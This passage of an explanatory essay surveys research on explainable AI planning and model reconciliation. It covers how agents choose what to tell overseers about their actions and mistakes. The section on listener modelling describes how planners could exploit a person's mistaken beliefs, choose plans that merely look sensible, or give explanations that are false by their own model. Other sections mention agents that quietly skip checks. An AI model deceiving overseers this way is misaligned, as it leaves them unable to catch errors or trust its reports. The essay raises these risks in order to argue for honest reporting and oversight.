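To see how much such explanations leave out, they removed random parts of a planning model and treated the result as the person's model. In one set of problems, the two models had ten differences, and the shortest complete explanation corrected only one or two of them. In another set, with five differences, it corrected four or five. How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends on how much of what the person doesn't know affects the plan.

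*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes studies with map displays in which people understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary. But according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations may be equally short, and people don't value them equally. Causal selection might help choose between explanations with the same number of corrections, if people prefer the correction that concerns the most abnormal fact.

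### When the agent doesn't know what the person believes

The robot in the example knew exactly what the nurse believed, but in practice it would have to guess. Researchers have tried several ways to handle this uncertainty. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) gives a weight to each belief the person might hold. Its program then looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable for that person and conflicts as little as possible with what they probably believe.

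An explainer can also learn what an overseer expects from the judgments of similar people. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) showed people a warehouse robot that makes a detour to an inspection station because it is carrying a fragile box. Participants read various messages and then marked which of the robot's moves made sense. A simple program trained on the answers of 38 participants predicted such judgments well. According to its predictions, the robot needed only to say that fragile boxes require inspection, because people would then infer that this box was fragile. The study excluded seven other participants who weren't puzzled by any of the robot's moves before reading an explanation, so the results apply to people who needed one.

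An agent can also find out what someone believes by talking to them. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) describes a procedure in which a robot proposes a plan and a person replies with a better one or says why the robot's won't work. In the paper's example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A. The robot's plan takes four actions, but the person thinks one is enough. After two corrections, the person agrees with the robot but is still mistaken about when it can lift one block off another. The dialogue never reveals this mistake because it doesn't change the length of the best plan here, though it would matter in a different arrangement of blocks.

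### What people wanted a kitchen robot to explain

All these methods determine what to say once something needs explaining. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also studied when a robot should explain itself. A belief-desire-intention robot keeps a record of its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first because the dishwasher door is closed and the robot can't open it with its hands full.

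Thirty-three people read up to six such scenarios. For each, they rated how surprised they were on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. They also rated six possible explanations of each action for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
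| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only its overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

People slightly preferred short explanations. Giving many beliefs instead of just the key circumstances lowered the rating by half a point, while giving only the goal or the action lowered it by almost three. These ratings favour including a detail when an agent is unsure whether to mention it, at least when the overseer has only one report to read. The study is weaker evidence about routine behaviour, because the researchers chose actions that were likely to surprise people.

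Wang and colleagues then wrote two algorithms. The first keeps a list of the actions the user expects to follow each action. If the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains itself and adds the action. The list can start empty or with familiar pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, and each user can have their own. The second algorithm composes the explanation. It gathers the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, such as the dishwasher being closed, and finds the next action that will change one of them.

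The algorithms were tested only in a simulated household, which showed that a robot of this type can run them, but not that the explanations help anyone. The survey came before the algorithms, so its participants didn't rate any of their explanations.

### Four ways to decide what to report

An agent that has to report to an overseer has at least four practical options. Take the agent that lost a table of customer records because a supplier sent a malformed file and the agent had skipped the file check, as it had all month. It could write:

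| Rule for choosing reasons | Report | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Use the overseer's norms | "The table was lost because I skipped the file check." | None |
| State the baseline | "The table was lost because of a malformed file, which was unusual compared with my other runs this month." | A phrase |
| Cite what either party finds abnormal | "The table was lost because a file was malformed and I had skipped the file check. It took both." | Up to double |
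| Always report certain categories | "The table was lost because of a malformed file. Checks skipped: file check (30 of 30 runs this month)." | A line for each category |

Using the overseer's norms gives the shortest useful report, but the agent has to know those norms, and language models are poor at predicting how one group's norms differ from another's. The overseer could tell the agent what they consider important. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang et al., 2023) tested something similar. People judged the sentiment of reviews with help from an AI, whose explanations highlighted the words they were likely to consider relevant. This made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but supplying their own preferences added to their workload. Using similar people's preferences avoids that extra work, although the paper attributes some of the benefits to people having a say themselves.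 The study tested relevance, not abnormality, so it supports fitting explanations to the reader more than it supports any particular way of doing so.

They also point out that people rarely explain things to help the listener find the explainer's mistakes. An overseer needs this help, so copying human habits of explanation may not be enough.

Stating the baseline makes clear what a cause is unusual compared with. It takes only a few words, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about the overseer. But the overseer still has to work out what the comparison hides. If the agent reports only what was unusual "compared with my other runs this month", it leaves out anything that was the same all month, and a busy reader may not think to ask what that was.

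The report that cites what either party finds abnormal includes both causes. It has at most twice as many reasons as the longer of the two lists it combines, and it is no longer than a single list when the agent and overseer agree. It therefore gets longer mostly when their norms differ, which is when the extra reasons are most useful. Because abnormal deflation can lead people to cite a normal factor, the rule should be widened to include whatever either party would cite, even if neither finds it abnormal. The agent should also say whether the outcome needed both causes, because the overseer can no longer infer this from which cause the agent cites.

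Reporting fixed categories depends least on anyone's sense of what is normal. The categories might include skipped safety checks, broken written rules, actions the agent can't undo and information it wasn't supposed to use. But an agent that handles 200 files a day without checking them would produce 6,000 notices in a 30-day month, and nobody would read them. Miller warns that explanations attached to every decision become less necessary and more distracting as people get used to a system. Reporting a count in one line, such as "30 of 30 runs", avoids most of this problem and lets the overseer see that skipping the check has become a habit, which separate notices would obscure.

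Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues that shows how hard it is to balance length against completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, but those explanations took more effort to follow. The researchers advised designers to be accurate and complete without overwhelming people, and Miller notes that these aims conflict.

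It is probably best to keep a short, fixed list of what the overseer must never miss and use the overseer's norms to choose which other reasons to include. When the agent calls something unusual, it can briefly say compared with what.

### When the overseer's expectations are a poor guide

The agent's estimate of the overseer may be wrong. If the hospital robot assumes that the nurse has seen the cabinet, it will find nothing to explain. The nurse can then ask, "Why didn't you take the short corridor?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the plan. The robot can try to plan a route through the short corridor and report that there isn't one, without knowing what the nurse believes. But people ask only when something puzzles them, and an overseer who reads that a supplier's malformed file caused the loss already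 has an answer that seems complete. The best safeguard is to report the most important categories of reasons whatever the estimate. For other categories, an agent that is unsure could report what any of several plausible overseers would cite, though this would make the report longer.

An agent can also be right about what the overseer expects and still fail to mention a broken rule, because the overseer has grown used to it. Suppose the overseer has known for a year that the file check doesn't run. The skipped check no longer surprises them, leaving model reconciliation no difference to correct. The kitchen robot's algorithm has a more extreme version of this weakness, because it stops explaining an action after the user has seen it once. That makes sense for opening a dishwasher, but it would let an agent report a skipped safety check once and never mention it again.

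The agent can deal with this by comparing its actions with the written rules, or with the procedure the overseer originally approved, rather than with what the overseer now expects. If a rule is obsolete and reporting every breach wastes time, the overseer can withdraw it, and the agent can stop reporting breaches of it. Withdrawing it is better than letting it lapse because nobody mentions it any more, since withdrawal requires someone to decide that the check is unnecessary.

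Sometimes the agent has good evidence that the overseer's expectations are mistaken. Suppose the overseer believes malformed files arrive every week, but this one was the first in a year. By the overseer's norms, the file isn't worth mentioning. An agent that cites only the skipped check gives a useful reason but doesn't correct the mistake. It could add, "This was the first malformed file in a year." The correction should be separate from the explanation, so that the overseer can see which belief the agent is disputing and check the evidence.

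Methods that model the listener can also be used to exploit the listener's mistakes. A planner can choose a worse plan because it looks more sensible to the person, which leaves the person's mistake undiscovered. Chakraborti and colleagues note that if corrections no longer have to agree with the planner's own model, the planner can give explanations that are false according to that model. Sreedharan and colleagues likewise point out that their learning method does not require messages to be true. Agents therefore need a separate requirement to give honest explanations, and overseers need logs to check those explanations against.

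Even an honest agent may be wrong where the person is right. As Vasileiou and colleagues observe, model reconciliation usually assumes that the agent's model is correct. It also stops as soon as the plan looks best, so it can omit facts that would have helped the person find an error. Suppose someone unlocked the yard gate this morning, but the robot's records still show it as locked. The nurse knows the gate is unlocked, but the shortest explanation mentions only the cabinet, so the nurse has no reason to object. The longer explanation, which includes the gate, would have exposed the mistake.

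*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments and lets them correct it. If someone asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's records and explains what is missing. The person can then reply, for example, "But the microwave is open!", and the system changes its record. This works for facts that the person can see, but the overseer must decide what the rules allow.

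The hardest case is a reason that has no counterpart in the overseer's model. Sometimes the agent only needs a better word. The robot that Besch and colleagues tested had stored a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. After they added a dictionary of such terms, the share of correct explanations of unmet conditions rose from 79% to 92%. But Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. An agent might hold a payment because of a pattern in its timing that nobody has named. The nearest familiar reason, such as "unusual amount", would be a false explanation, even if the overseer found it easy to accept.

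In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that models could teach people such concepts through conversation. The model would keep track of what the person understands, introduce a new word for the concept, and build up its meaning with examples. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters ideas from the game-playing program AlphaZero. The payment agent could show its overseer pairs of similar payments, one held and one let through, and ask the overseer to predict what it would do with new ones. But Kim and colleagues warn that this approach may miss important behaviour if a model is deceptive, and that examining a model's internal workings may be better when the stakes are high. If the overseer still can't predict which payments the agent will hold, they can't judge its reason, and a person should decide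 the important cases.
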